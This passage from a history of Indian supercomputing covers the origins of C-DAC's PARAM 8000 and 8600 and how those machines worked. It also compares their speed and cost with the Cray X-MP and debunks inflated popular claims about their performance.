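CHIPPS was less closely connected with the dispute. In February 1988 the Department of Science and Technology contracted the Centre for Development of Telematics (C-DOT), a government body that designed telephone exchanges, to build a parallel computer with a peak speed of 640 MFLOPS. C-DOT set itself a sustained-speed target of 200 MFLOPS. According to Patnaik, the designers intended the machine mainly for weather forecasting and radio astronomy. The government had therefore ordered an Indian weather computer four months after agreeing to buy an American one. It may have wanted a backup in case of further delay, or just more capacity.

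Scientists at the Indian Institute of Science were also working on parallel computing before C-DAC existed. *An annotated bibliography of research in parallel computing*, by Ghoshal and Rajaraman, lists ninety publications by the institute's researchers from 1985 to 1991. In 1986, The Times of India published an article titled *Parallel Computing a New Thrust Area*. An archive of Indian computing history links the article to the Department of Electronics and to N. Seshagiri, the official who was then complaining about American offers of old technology.

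All these groups were responding to a technical change. A Cray needed custom high-speed circuits that India could not make, but a parallel computer could use off-the-shelf microprocessors. Venkataraman and Neelakantan concluded that they could build a parallel machine but not a Cray. They knew that the California Institute of Technology had connected 64 Intel 8086 chips into a computer called the Hypercube. It was much slower than a Cray, but it showed that the method worked on a wide range of scientific problems.

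Venkataraman blamed India's shortage of large computers partly on the American embargo, which he traced to the nuclear test of 1974. He also blamed India's lack of foreign exchange, the pressure on laboratories to buy from the Electronics Corporation of India, and officials who knew little about computers. The Cray dispute was therefore only one of the reasons Indian scientists lacked computing power. It did not give India the idea of a parallel computer, but it probably helped turn small laboratory projects into a national programme. NAL had struggled to find money for Flosolver, while C-DAC received a budget of Rs 375 million.

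### The First Mission

The government gave C-DAC three years to deliver a parallel computer with a peak speed of 1,000 MFLOPS, or 1 GFLOPS. According to Kuvelkar, the computer also needed memory, disk storage and graphics to match its processors, as well as software for writing parallel programs, and C-DAC had to get three or four large applications of national importance running on it.

C-DAC had a numerical target only for peak speed. For sustained speed, its goal was a "plausible" figure over a range of scientific and engineering programs. This made the main target easier to reach, because a parallel computer's peak speed is the sum of its processors' peak speeds, and C-DAC could raise it by adding processors. C-DOT's target for CHIPPS was stricter in this respect, since it required 200 MFLOPS on real work.

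Bhatkar was an electrical engineer with a doctorate from the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Delhi and no background in supercomputers. From 1980 to 1987 he directed a government electronics laboratory in Trivandrum, Kerala, where his projects included colour television and traffic lights controlled by microprocessors. IIT Delhi's *Distinguished Alumni Awards* lists him as an adviser in the Department of Electronics from 1987 to 1989, so he was there while the department was setting up C-DAC. The department's top civil servant, K. P. P. Nambiar, knew him from Kerala's state electronics company and brought him in to lead the project.

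Bhatkar chose Pune because he wanted to be away from Delhi, according to Dataquest's *Lifetime Achievement Award 2003*. C-DAC followed the model of C-DOT, which also had a fixed mission and considerable independence from its ministry. Pitroda, who chaired C-DAC's board for a time, recalled that both organisations deliberately hired young engineers. C-DAC grew from a small core team in August 1988 to 200 scientists and engineers at the end of 1992, with centres in Pune, Bangalore and Delhi. Patnaik estimates that its first two models, the PARAM 8000 and 8600, took more than 300 person-years of work. Kuvelkar gives 300 for the PARAM 8000 alone, which would mean an average of 100 people over three years.

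Gandhi raised the Cray issue with Reagan, approved the Indian programme and gave it priority. Pitroda says the project then went to the Scientific Advisory Council, a group of scientists who advised the prime minister. Nambiar and Narayanan handled it within the government.

### The three questions

Popular histories of PARAM often include a conversation in which Gandhi asks Bhatkar whether India could build a supercomputer, how long it would take, and how much it would cost. Bhatkar answers that he has only seen a picture of a Cray. He says the project would take less time than India has spent trying to import one, and would cost less than a Cray, including the cost of creating a new institution. Gandhi is pleased and approves the project.

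The earliest traceable version is Bhatkar's own, in the interview with Katdare. He mentions a January 2012 speech there, so he told the story about 25 years after the event. In 2017, The Better India's *The Little Known Story of How India's First Indigenous Supercomputer* repeated the exchange almost word for word, but added "But, yes, we can" to Bhatkar's reply to the first question. In the interview, that reply is neither yes nor no.

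Earlier articles either tell the story differently or leave it out. In Outlook India's 1998 version, Gandhi asks why India cannot make a supercomputer, and it is Nambiar who asks Bhatkar, "Can we do this?" Dataquest's 2003 profile quotes Bhatkar on the struggle to build PARAM but does not include a conversation with Gandhi.

The Cray model in Bhatkar's account does not fit his dates. He recalled promising a machine as capable as a Cray Y-MP for less than the price of one, but he dates Gandhi's decision to 1987, when India was negotiating for an X-MP, and Cray introduced the Y-MP in 1988. He also recalled promising to finish in less than three years, which is close to the deadline C-DAC later received. He may have set that deadline himself, or his memory of the promise may have changed to match it.

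Pitroda tells a similar story, but in his version he was the one who assured Gandhi, on the day of Reagan's call, that India could build a supercomputer in three years at most for about $30 million, roughly the price of the Cray. Both men could be right, since a prime minister might ask more than one adviser the same questions. But each gives himself the decisive part, and no document from the time supports either account. Gandhi very likely did discuss feasibility, time and cost with Bhatkar before approving the project, but the quotations are a late recollection and should not count as a record of their conversation.

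### What the programme cost

The promise about cost can be checked against reported figures. Narayanan announced Rs 370 million in February 1988, and Patnaik gives a similar budget for the First Mission, Rs 375 million. Down To Earth reported in 1993 that C-DAC had invested Rs 370 million. Kuvelkar gives a lower figure of Rs 300 million, but it dates from three decades later, and Narayanan's answer is better evidence.

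The dollar cost about 13.9 rupees on average in 1988, so the budget was worth about $27 million:

Rs 375 million ÷ 13.9 = $27 million

Patnaik converts the same sum to about $12 million. This implies a rate of 31 rupees to the dollar, which was correct when he was writing in the mid-1990s but not when the government approved the budget, because the rupee lost more than half its value in between. Other accounts give $10 million, which requires either the same sum at 37.5 rupees to the dollar, a rate from the later 1990s, or Kuvelkar's lower budget at the rate of about 1993.

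The rupee was already falling while C-DAC was spending the money. If C-DAC spent it evenly from August 1988 to July 1991, the total was about $22 million at each year's average exchange rate.

At the correct exchange rates, the programme was somewhat more expensive than the $20 million X-MP/14, although the figures of $10 million and $12 million make it look much cheaper. C-DAC's budget was also larger than any of the Cray prices in rupees. The $20 million was worth about Rs 260 million in October 1987. Down To Earth put the price of an advanced Cray at up to Rs 300 million in 1993, and gave the weather Cray's cost as Rs 200 million in 1994.

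Bhatkar's promise might still have held for the machine he named, a Y-MP with several processors. It was a bigger computer than the X-MP/14, and he included the cost of site preparation and installation. Pitroda's estimate of $30 million was close to the actual budget, though well above the reported price of the Cray that India bought. Unlike the price of a single Cray, C-DAC's budget also covered staff, laboratories, software and user training.

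## How did the PARAM 8000 work, and which parts of it were Indian?

The PARAM 8000 was a parallel computer with up to 256 nodes, each built around a transputer, a microprocessor from the British company Inmos. C-DAC designed the circuit boards, the network and the software in India but imported the chips. Its successor, the PARAM 8600, did most of its arithmetic on an American chip, the Intel i860. PARAM means "supreme" in Sanskrit and, as Patnaik notes, is also short for "parallel machine".

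### The transputer and the node

With most microprocessors of the 1980s, a designer who wanted several to work together had to add other chips to carry data between them. Inmos put those circuits on the transputer. Each transputer had four links, each carrying data in both directions, one bit at a time. *The transputer*, a University of Edinburgh web page, explains that the chips could communicate with very little extra circuitry, even if their internal clocks ran at different speeds.

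The links were not especially fast. In a newsgroup post, *What Ever Became of the "Transputer"*, Bhandarkar (1999) gives their speed as 10 million bits a second. He thought their only advantage was saving space for communication hardware.

Each PARAM 8000 node was a transputer, a T800 or T805, with its own memory, and the nodes exchanged data by sending messages. In occam, the programming language Inmos designed for the transputer, a message passes only when both sides are ready, so the node that is ready first waits for the other.

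Patnaik gives the peak speed of a T805 as 4.25 MFLOPS. The First Mission's target of 1,000 MFLOPS therefore required at least 236 nodes, and 256 nodes gave a peak of 1,088 MFLOPS.

### The network

Each transputer had only four links, so most messages had to pass through other nodes. C-DAC would have needed 63 links on each node and 2,016 cables in all to connect every pair of nodes directly in a 64-node machine.

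The simplest arrangement is a square of eight rows and eight columns, with each node linked to the nodes above, below, left and right of it. A message between opposite corners takes 14 hops. Extra cables joining the left edge to the right and the top to the bottom reduce the longest route to eight hops. The Hypercube design from the California Institute of Technology would cut it to six, but would need six links on every node. With four links per node, a hypercube can have no more than 16 nodes.

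Users could reconfigure the PARAM 8000's network, changing which nodes were neighbours to suit their program. A fluid calculation works well on nodes arranged in a square, while a program that passes data through a series of stages needs only a chain. Programmers had to think about the arrangement until the PARAM 9000 of 1994, whose switches put every node at the same distance from every other.

C-DAC built a 64-node prototype in barely two years and took it to CONPAR 90, a parallel computing conference in Zurich, in September 1990. The 256-node machine followed in August 1991. Patnaik is clear that 64 was the size of the prototype, though some accounts give that number for the August 1991 machine. A 64-node machine, with a peak speed of only 272 MFLOPS, would also have missed the First Mission's target.

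### The host, the disks and PARAS

Users reached the transputers through a host, an ordinary computer on which they prepared and started their programs. According to Venkataraman, the equivalent part of PACE, the defence ministry's parallel computer, accepted a job, divided it into packages, sent them to the processors and assembled the results. The full PARAM 8000 could work with several hosts and several users at once.

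The full machine also had a disk array, a group of disks that can read and write at the same time. A forecasting program regularly saves the state of its whole grid. With a single disk, 256 nodes would have to queue to save their parts, which would cancel some of the benefit of having so many nodes.

C-DAC called its programming environment PARAS, after a mythical stone that turns iron into gold. It gave programmers tools for writing and running parallel programs. By the time of the PARAM 9000, PARAS also included a small operating system for the nodes. The operating system ran the programs, managed memory and delivered messages, according to a profile that C-DAC published in the late 1990s.

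Programmers still had to decide how to divide the work, because no compiler of the time could efficiently divide a large program written for one processor among 64. C-DAC staff helped scientists rewrite their programs, and C-DAC workshops trained more than 200 scientists and engineers.

### A fluid problem on 64 nodes

The temperature rule from the first section, with its seven operations per point, shows how such a program runs. Suppose the grid has 512 rows and 512 columns, or 262,144 points. A PARAM 8000 with 64 nodes in a square would handle it like this:

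1. The host sends every node the program and the starting temperatures for one block of 64 by 64 points.
2. Each node sends the 64 temperatures along each side of its block to the neighbour on that side, and receives 64 in return.
3. Each node calculates new temperatures for its 4,096 points.
4. The nodes repeat steps 2 and 3 until they reach the end of the forecast.
5. The nodes send their blocks back to the host, or save them on the disks.

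In the second step, each link carries 64 numbers in each direction. If a number takes up 64 bits, that is 4,096 bits, which take 0.41 milliseconds to send at 10 million bits a second. All four links can work at once, so the whole exchange takes no longer than that. The third step takes 28,672 operations, which a node at its peak of 4.25 MFLOPS finishes in 6.75 milliseconds. A full time step therefore lasts 7.16 milliseconds. One node with enough memory for the whole grid would need 432 milliseconds, so 64 nodes are about 60 times as fast as one.

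The result depends heavily on block size. Halving a block's side cuts the calculation to a quarter but the exchange only to half. The table shows the same arithmetic for two grids.

| Grid | Nodes | Block per node | Calculation per step | Exchange per step | Speed-up over one node |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 × 512 | 64 | 64 × 64 | 6.75 ms | 0.41 ms | 60 |
| 512 × 512 | 256 | 32 × 32 | 1.69 ms | 0.20 ms | 228 |
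| 64 × 64 | 64 | 8 × 8 | 0.105 ms | 0.051 ms | 43 |
| 64 × 64 | 256 | 4 × 4 | 0.026 ms | 0.026 ms | 130 |

In the last row, the nodes spend half their time exchanging data, and 256 of them do the work of 130.

These figures leave out the fixed delay at the start of every message, which affects small blocks most. They also assume that a node always calculates at its peak speed. A slower node would spend a larger share of its time calculating, so the speed-up would be higher even though the program took longer.

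Other programs put very different loads on the network. In a Monte Carlo calculation, which estimates a result from many random trials, each node can run its own trials and hardly needs to communicate. Processing radar images requires much more communication. Geospatial World's *How US sanctions spurred India to develop high-performance computing*, by a former deputy director at ISRO, India's space agency, describes promising tests on two other Indian parallel computers, NAL's Flosolver and a cluster at the Bhabha Atomic Research Centre. However, the images involved so much data that communication between the processors limited the speed. ISRO later processed radar images on a PARAM.

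Patnaik calls the PARAM 8000's scalability excellent in many applications, including fluid dynamics and Monte Carlo simulation, meaning that programs sped up nearly in proportion to the number of nodes. Scalability does not measure how close each node came to its peak speed.

### Amdahl's law

Even with perfect links, part of a program may be impossible to divide. In the fluid example, the host has to read the starting data before sending any out, and one node may have to add up the results from all the others to check for errors. The other nodes wait while this happens.

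Suppose a program takes 100 minutes on one node, and five of those minutes are serial work that can't be split among nodes. With 64 nodes, the other 95 minutes shrink to about 1.5, for a total of 6.5 minutes. With 256 nodes they shrink to about 0.4, for a total of 5.4 minutes, so C-DAC would have saved the user about one minute by adding 192 nodes.

Gene Amdahl, an American computer designer, made this argument in 1967. If *s* is the serial share of the running time on one node and *N* is the number of nodes, then

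speed-up = 1 ÷ (s + (1 − s) ÷ N)

However large *N* becomes, the speed-up cannot exceed 1 ÷ *s*.

| Serial share | Speed-up with 64 nodes | Speed-up with 256 nodes | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 60 | 204 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 39 | 72 | 100 |
| 5% | 15 | 19 | 20 |

Amdahl's law assumes a fixed problem size. Scientists with a bigger computer often use a finer grid, which increases the calculation more than the set-up work, so the serial share falls. But a weather service with a fixed grid and a deadline cannot avoid the limit this way.

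The law also explains why slow nodes were a weakness even when there were many of them. A PARAM 8000 ran the serial part of a program at the speed of a single transputer, 4.25 MFLOPS at best, while a Cray could run that part on its one very fast processor.

### The PARAM 8600

By early 1992, C-DAC had concluded that the transputer was not powerful enough. Bhandarkar recalled that the T800 had outperformed its contemporary, Intel's 386, but that Intel's next chip, the 486, was much faster and the next transputer, the T9000, was late. C-DAC chose another Intel processor, the i860, which had a peak speed of 60 MFLOPS, 14 times that of a T805. Seventeen i860s could therefore reach the 1,000 MFLOPS that had required 236 transputers.

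The i860 had no transputer links, so C-DAC gave each PARAM 8600 node one i860 for arithmetic and four transputers to carry messages. C-DAC wanted customers to be able to upgrade a PARAM 8000 by replacing only its node boards. It also extended PARAS to the new machine, so programmers saw the same system and could move their programs across easily.

The fluid example shows why one transputer per node might not have been enough. An i860 at peak speed would calculate a block of 64 by 64 points in 0.48 milliseconds instead of 6.75. The exchange over four links would still take 0.41 milliseconds, so the i860 would be idle for almost half the time. Four transputers have 16 links in total. If all 16 carried data to other nodes, the exchange would take 0.10 milliseconds. The real gain was probably smaller, because the transputers in a node would have needed some of their links to reach one another.

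One i860 could also run the serial part of a program, which limits the speedup from adding processors (Amdahl's law), up to 14 times as fast as one transputer.

Four PARAM 8000 nodes had a combined peak of 17 MFLOPS. One PARAM 8600 node, with the same number of transputers plus an i860, had 77 MFLOPS, about four and a half times as much. This agrees with Patnaik's statement that one cluster of the new machine had the power of four clusters of the old one.

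Processor counts for the PARAM 8600 are confusing because some refer to transputers and others to i860s. A 1993 report lists the largest version with 256 parallel processors, 64 sequential processors and a peak speed of 6 GFLOPS. These figures fit a machine of 64 nodes, each with four transputers and one i860. If the machine had contained 256 i860s, as some lists suggest, their combined peak would have been 15 GFLOPS.

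Goodman and colleagues give 1.5 GFLOPS for a version with 64 processors, which makes sense if they counted only the transputers and the machine also had 16 i860s. Using the chip speeds Patnaik gives, the total is 1.2 GFLOPS for this version and 4.9 for the larger one. Both published figures are about a fifth higher, so C-DAC probably used a higher rating for the i860.

### What was Indian and what was imported?

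Patnaik writes that C-DAC developed everything "from the root level" and imported only the chips.

| Part | Source |
|---|---|
| T800 and T805 transputers | Inmos, Britain |
| i860 processors (PARAM 8600 only) | Intel, United States |
| Node boards | C-DAC |
| Network hardware | C-DAC, using the links on Inmos's chips |
| PARAS and other system software | C-DAC |
| Scientific programs | C-DAC with Indian universities, laboratories and companies |

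C-DAC's profile also lists system boards and networking components among the parts its engineers designed. The software for the two models came to more than a million lines of code, and Patnaik's estimate of 300 person-years of work covers both hardware and software. His remark about the chips is only a summary, and C-DAC may also have bought the disk drives and host computers abroad.

The imported chips, called transputers, made up more of the PARAM 8000 than the phrase "only the chips" suggests. They contained both the arithmetic circuits and the communication links, the two parts that India would have found hardest to make itself. C-DAC's engineers decided how to connect hundreds of transputers, designed the boards that held them and wrote the software that made them usable as one computer.

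That was still a substantial achievement. Goodman and colleagues concluded from India's machines that a country could develop advanced computers without a strong chip industry of its own. Research groups in Russia and China were also building parallel computers from transputers, and Russia's Kvant institute combined them with i860s, as C-DAC did. When the transputer became too slow, C-DAC could change the processor and keep both its own software and its users' programs.

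### ANUCO

ANURAG, the defence laboratory in Hyderabad that built PACE, tried to replace one of the machine's imported chips with an Indian design. Each PACE node had a Motorola 68030 processor and a Motorola 68882 coprocessor for floating-point arithmetic. Venkataraman's team knew from the beginning that the 68882 would not be fast enough, so it decided to design a better one.

Venkataraman thought Motorola's chip could be beaten, because he knew that a small American company had designed a successful replacement for Intel's equivalent. Sceptics pointed out that Motorola had hundreds of designers and far more experience. Arunachalam, who had proposed PACE, supported the project.

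The new chip, ANUCO (short for ANURAG's co-processor), had more than 100,000 transistors. Venkataraman describes it as the most complex chip designed in India up to that time. ANURAG had to send the design abroad for manufacture. When the chip finally worked, it was three times as fast as the 68882, as the designers had intended. An American company had also tried to outdo the 68882 but had given up.

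By then the success had lost much of its value. The project had run late, partly because of delays at the foreign factory, and newer processors were much faster than the 68030, even when it was paired with ANUCO. ANURAG also had trouble arranging volume production with an overseas manufacturer. For its next machine, PACE+, the laboratory bought commercial HyperSPARC processors. PACE+ approached 1 GFLOPS with 32 nodes, a quarter of the number in the original PACE.

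Venkataraman, who had led the project, still considered ANUCO a success because it introduced custom chip design to India's defence laboratories. He also concluded that a country needs chip factories as well as chip designers. ANUCO would have reduced ANURAG's dependence on Motorola but made it depend on a foreign chip factory. C-DAC avoided the delay by buying its processors, and could switch to a faster one when it came out.

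### Did the chips need export licences?

Transputers needed a British export licence, at least by 1990. In a written answer on 18 July, John Redwood, a trade minister, told Parliament that exporters needed a licence to send transputers "to any destination", which included India (Hansard, 1990). The government had refused one licence in the previous six months, and exporters had withdrawn several other applications, but Redwood did not name the countries involved.

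British politicians were worried about military use. In June, a member of Parliament had asked how the government would stop Iraq from guiding missiles with transputers that Jordan had ordered. In a reply also printed in Hansard (1990), Redwood said that officials judged applications involving missile guidance case by case under stringent criteria. India had a missile programme too, so a British official could have raised the same objection to a large Indian order.

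Britain evidently did not block C-DAC's supply of transputers, because the centre had 64 running by September 1990 and 256 by August 1991. C-DAC may have bought some before the rule took effect, or through a dealer, but most likely Britain granted the licences.

The former ISRO official writing in Geospatial World recalled that the transputer was an English device and so "not under the US embargo". This fairly describes who controlled the chip, but it overlooks the British licence. American control was not entirely out of the question either. In March 1985, a member of Parliament asked about an American claim that Inmos needed a US licence to re-export its own technology from Britain. According to Hansard (1985), the minister replied that the US government knew of Britain's objections to such claims, and that he knew of no particular difficulties for Inmos.

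The i860 was a more direct test of American policy because Intel was an American company. It is unclear whether Intel or its dealers needed a licence to sell the chip to India. The United States did control some products less powerful than supercomputers. Siddhartha (1996) noted in *Regimes of Denial and our Required Responses to Them*, a presentation to Indian industry, that in 1993 Washington licensed workstation exports to several Indian institutions, with conditions. Officials may have treated the i860 the same way. However, Goodman and colleagues describe both the i860 and the T800 as commercially available and mention no restriction on India's purchases.

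Even with a licence requirement, chips were harder to control than Crays because they were smaller and more common. The National Research Council observed in *Dual-Use Technologies and Export Control in the Post-Cold War Era* (1994) that leading-edge technologies became mainstream within a few years of their introduction.

The American threshold of 195 MTOPS also applied to complete machines. One i860 was well below it, but four had a combined peak of 240 MFLOPS, and C-DAC could connect them in Pune.

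## How did PARAM compare with the Cray in speed, cost and use?

On real programs, the full PARAM 8000 was about as fast as one processor of a Cray X-MP. It did the same amount of arithmetic for much less money, but users first had to rewrite their programs for it. Popular histories wrongly claim both that it was 28 times as powerful as the Cray and that it was the second fastest computer in the world.

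### Peak and sustained speed

The 256-node PARAM 8000 had a peak speed of 1,088 MFLOPS. Patnaik reports that it sustained 100 to 200 MFLOPS in actual applications, or 9 to 18 per cent of its peak. He took his details of the machine from a technical report by Bhatkar, C-DAC's director, who had no reason to understate its performance.

The Cray ran much closer to its peak speed than PARAM did. O'Neill's *Performance of the ECMWF IFS T799 L91 Spectral Model* lists the speeds of the European weather centre's computers on its forecasting program. The centre's two-processor Cray X-MP sustained 235 MFLOPS out of a possible 420, and a later four-processor model with a faster clock sustained 453 out of 944.

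Dividing the four-processor figure by four gives an estimate of 113 MFLOPS for the one-processor X-MP/14. The forecasting program ran 1.82 times as fast on two processors as on one, so dividing the two-processor figure by 1.82 gives 129. The X-MP/14 therefore sustained about 120 MFLOPS, a little over half its peak.

| Machine | Peak (MFLOPS) | Sustained (MFLOPS) | Share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
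| Cray X-MP, one processor (estimate) | 210–236 | about 120 | 50–60% |
| Cray X-MP, two processors | 420 | 235 | 56% |
| Cray Y-MP, eight processors (1989) | 2,700 | 1,100 | 42% |
| PARAM 8000, 256 nodes | 1,088 | 100–200 | 9–18% |
| PARAM 8600, 16 nodes | 1,232 | 100–200 | 8–16% |

O'Neill's figures may be too high. He gives 100 MFLOPS for the Cray-1A, while other accounts of the same machine give 40 or 50. If he overstated the X-MP by as much, the X-MP/14 sustained only about 60 MFLOPS, and the PARAM 8000 was two or three times as fast. The programs also differed, since the Cray figures come from a weather model and Patnaik's range covers several kinds of program that C-DAC had helped to adapt.

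Slow links between the nodes explain only part of the gap between PARAM's peak and actual speed. At 100 to 200 MFLOPS in total, each of the 256 nodes averaged 0.4 to 0.8 MFLOPS, against a peak of 4.25. Yet many programs sped up nearly in proportion to the number of nodes, so in those programs a node working alone must also have run far below its peak. Real programs spend much of their time fetching numbers from memory and working out where to find the next ones, which leaves the arithmetic circuits idle.

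Other Indian parallel computers had the same problem. The Bhabha Atomic Research Centre (BARC), India's main nuclear laboratory, built one called ANUPAM from i860 processors. By Patnaik's figures, eight nodes had a peak of 800 MFLOPS. They reached 52 MFLOPS on Linpack, a standard test that solves a large set of equations, and 106 MFLOPS, or 13 per cent of the peak, when multiplying matrices. Patnaik gives an efficiency of 88 per cent for the multiplication, but he means that eight nodes did 88 per cent of eight times the work of one node, which is possible even if every node is slow.

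Most Indian scientists could not use a Cray, so a better comparison for them was with the computers India already had. In 1988 the country's mainframes and minicomputers had peak speeds below 10 MFLOPS, and a full PARAM 8000 sustained at least ten times their peak. According to Patnaik, even a single node was sometimes faster than a MicroVAX.

### "28 times more powerful"

Auerbach made this comparison in 1993 about the latest PARAM, and in the same sentence he called that machine far less powerful than the most advanced Cray models.

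The latest PARAM was then the 8600, and the Cray was No. 1205, the machine built for Bangalore. The largest PARAM 8600 had a peak speed of 6 GFLOPS. Dividing that by 28 gives 214 MFLOPS for No. 1205, very close to the peak of one X-MP processor. The "28 times" figure therefore compares the PARAM's peak speed with that of a one-processor Cray.

Later accounts applied the figure to the PARAM 8000 and the Cray that India had originally requested, though it came from a comparison of two other machines.

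| PARAM | Cray | Ratio of peak speeds | Ratio of sustained speeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8600, 64 nodes | X-MP, one processor | 28 | 3 to 7 |
| 8000, 256 nodes | X-MP, one processor | 5 | 0.8 to 1.7 |
| 8000, 256 nodes | X-MP, two processors | 2.6 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

The figure of 3 to 7 in the first row is based on the optimistic assumption that 64 nodes of a PARAM 8600 would sustain four times the speed of 16 nodes. The last row is the closest match to the X-MP/24 that the United States refused to export. That Cray probably had a higher sustained speed than the machine India built after the refusal.

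Another misleading comparison of peak speeds appeared in 1996, when Martin and Raghuram wrote that C-DAC's newest model, at 2 GFLOPS, was theoretically ten times as powerful as Cray's J90. That ratio is correct only for a single J90 processor, which had a peak of 200 MFLOPS, and Cray sold the J90 with up to 32 processors.

### "Second fastest in the world"

The Better India reported that the PARAM 8000 had been benchmarked at 5 GFLOPS and was the second fastest supercomputer in the world. But 5 GFLOPS is more than four times the peak speed of a 256-node PARAM 8000. It is close to the peak of the largest PARAM 8600, so the writer probably credited the older machine with the newer one's speed, as in the "28 times" claim.

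Faster computers were on sale in America before C-DAC finished its prototype. The eight-processor Cray Y-MP of 1989 had a peak speed of 2.7 GFLOPS. It sustained 1.1 GFLOPS on a weather model, 5 to 11 times the sustained speed of the full PARAM 8000. The 64-node prototype that C-DAC took to Zurich in 1990 had a tenth of the Y-MP's peak speed.

PARAM was not second among parallel computers either. Nanjundiah (2008) mentions Intel's 512-processor Touchstone Delta in *HPC*, a survey of computing for climate models. The Delta went to the California Institute of Technology in 1991 and used the i860, the chip that C-DAC adopted the following year. At 60 MFLOPS per chip, the Delta's peak was about 31 GFLOPS.

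An older version of the claim is more modest, since it ranks countries at one event rather than all the computers in the world. Wikipedia's article on PARAM once said that the prototype had beaten most other systems in benchmarks at a "Zurich Supercomputing Show", placing India second after the United States. On the article's discussion page, an editor wrote that they could find no record of such benchmarks.

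Patnaik says only that the Zurich conference showed the international community an Indian parallel computer comparable to those developed in Europe. This is plausible, since several European groups were also building machines from transputers. The prototype may well have come second in some informal test among the computers that exhibitors had brought. But manufacturers did not bring the Cray Y-MP to conferences, so even a good result would show little about how PARAM ranked worldwide.

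### Price

Auerbach gave PARAM's price as $350,000, against $10 million for a basic Cray. He did not say how many nodes that price included, but the machine was probably small. The table shows what the price would mean for three sizes of PARAM 8000 if speed rose in proportion to the number of nodes.

| Machine and price | Sustained speed (MFLOPS) | Price per sustained MFLOPS |
|---|---|---|
| PARAM 8000, $350,000 for 16 nodes | 6–12 | $28,000–56,000 |
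| PARAM 8000, $350,000 for 64 nodes | 25–50 | $7,000–14,000 |
| PARAM 8000, $350,000 for 256 nodes | 100–200 | $1,750–3,500 |
| Cray No. 1205, $10 million | about 120 | $83,000 |
| Cray X-MP/14, $20 million in 1987 | about 120 | $167,000 |

PARAM was almost certainly cheaper than the Cray per unit of useful speed, perhaps by a factor of ten. The Cray would have been better value only if $350,000 bought about ten PARAM nodes or fewer. The comparison somewhat favors PARAM, because the Cray, No. 1205, was out of date by 1993.

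A small, 64-node PARAM would have taken two to five times as long as the Cray X-MP/14 to do the same job. A laboratory with many modest problems could accept the longer runs, but they were too slow for a forecaster with a deadline.

NAL made a similar claim for Flosolver, its own parallel computer. In 1994, U. N. Sinha, who led the team, told Down To Earth that Flosolver had the same computing power as the weather centre's Cray and would cost Rs 5 million, against Rs 200 million for the Cray. Patnaik reports that the eight-processor Flosolver sustained just over 15 MFLOPS on NAL's air-flow problems. On those figures, the Cray was about eight times as fast as Flosolver but cost 40 times as much, so Flosolver did about five times as much arithmetic per rupee.

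Indian buyers could pay for a PARAM in rupees, while a Cray required dollars, which India was short of. Lisa Kjaer, who handled trade policy for Cray in Washington, told Auerbach that an Indian company would no longer buy a Cray, partly for this reason and partly because of PARAM's price and its contribution to India's own technology. She said Cray's product was better, but not by enough to overcome Indian anger at the American controls. Kjaer had a motive to stress the competition because she was arguing for looser export rules, but she also had a motive to play down a rival's quality, and she did not dispute that PARAM was cheaper.

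None of these prices includes the work of moving programs to the new machine. Moving a small program might take days. Venkataraman recalled that scientists from many institutions tried the defence ministry's parallel computer, PACE, while it was still being developed. Almost none had written a parallel program before, but all were using it comfortably within a week. Moving a large program written for a Cray took much more work.

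### The weather model on Indian machines

India tested its parallel computers on the program that the Cray ran every day. After holding a meeting on future supercomputers for weather forecasting on 23 November 1992, the Department of Science and Technology invited the developers of Indian parallel machines to adapt the weather centre's forecasting model, known as T80. Sinha and Nanjundiah (1998) write in *Usability of parallel processing computers in numerical weather prediction* that the aims were to find out whether the machines could handle a large application with reasonable ease, and to compare them on the same program with the same starting data. C-DAC, NAL and BARC took part, with help from the weather centre.

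The Cray that the Indian machines had to match may have been more powerful than the one the United States originally sold. NCMRWF, the weather centre, describes its 1989 machine as an X-MP/14 and mentions no upgrade before 2001. But Patnaik, in the mid-1990s, and a later account from BARC both list an X-MP/216 there, which had two processors and 16 million words of memory. If Patnaik and BARC are right, India eventually got the second processor it was refused in 1987, and its own machines were competing with a Cray that could sustain about 235 MFLOPS.

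#### Why T80 suited the Cray

T80 was a spectral model, which represents temperature, wind and humidity as sums of waves wrapped around the globe. The number 80 is the largest number of waves around a circle of latitude. The temperature example in the first section instead stores a value at every grid point, and each point needs only its neighbours' values. With waves, the program can calculate slopes, such as the change of pressure from west to east, exactly. Waves are less convenient for rain or sunlight, which the program has to calculate at individual places.

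At every time step, the program therefore converted the waves to values on a grid, did part of its work there and converted the results back. Nanjundiah explains that the conversion to waves has two stages:

1. A Fourier transform finds the waves along each circle of latitude.
2. A Legendre transform combines the results from all the circles, in a weighted sum from pole to pole.

Both stages work on long lists of numbers, which is what a vector computer does best. Nanjundiah notes that spectral models and vector machines both became popular in the 1980s.

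The second stage is a problem on a parallel computer. The Indian teams gave each node a band of latitudes. A node could do the first stage alone, but the second stage needed a contribution from every node, so all the nodes had to exchange data at every time step.

The time this took depended on how the nodes passed their numbers. In a ring, each node adds its numbers to the running total and passes it to the next. The final total then has to travel back to all the others. With *n* nodes, this takes 2 × (n − 1) transfers, one after another, or 14 for eight nodes and 126 for 64. If several pairs of nodes can exchange data at the same time, they can add their numbers in a tree, which takes six rounds for eight nodes and 12 for 64. Flosolver's processors shared one slow communication channel, so NAL had to use the ring.

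C-DAC adapted the model to the PARAM 8600. According to Nanjundiah, its engineers cut the running time considerably by keeping the most frequently used variables in the i860's fast memory and replacing parts of the program with system routines. C-DAC also used a hypercube pattern of exchanges to add up the contributions.

#### The results

The most direct comparison of running times is from June 1994. Down To Earth reported that the 50,000-line program took longer on NAL's four-processor Flosolver than on the Cray. Sinha expected an eight-processor version to match the Cray's speed. The government had by then asked NAL to build one as a standby for the Cray.

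People who had worked on PARAM disagreed about its results. Lokesh Bhasin had helped adapt the model at C-DAC before joining the company that sold Crays in India. He told Martin and Raghuram that PARAM "did not give exact results", had not sped up properly as C-DAC added processors, and was unstable in its performance. Bhatkar replied that the program had been written for a Cray and that PARAM had still met the benchmarks. He showed the reporters a test in which the running time fell sharply. Each man's opinion favoured the machine his employer sold.

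The complaint about exact results may be less serious than it sounds. Computers round every sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digit. These differences grow in a weather model, and Nanjundiah points out that no two computers produce identical forecasts. A method published in 1997 helps distinguish harmless rounding from a programming error. It measures how fast the new machine's results diverge from those of a trusted computer, and compares this with how fast the trusted computer's own results diverge after a tiny change in the starting data. If the new machine's results diverge no faster, the program is probably correct. Rounding would not explain the poor speed-up, though.

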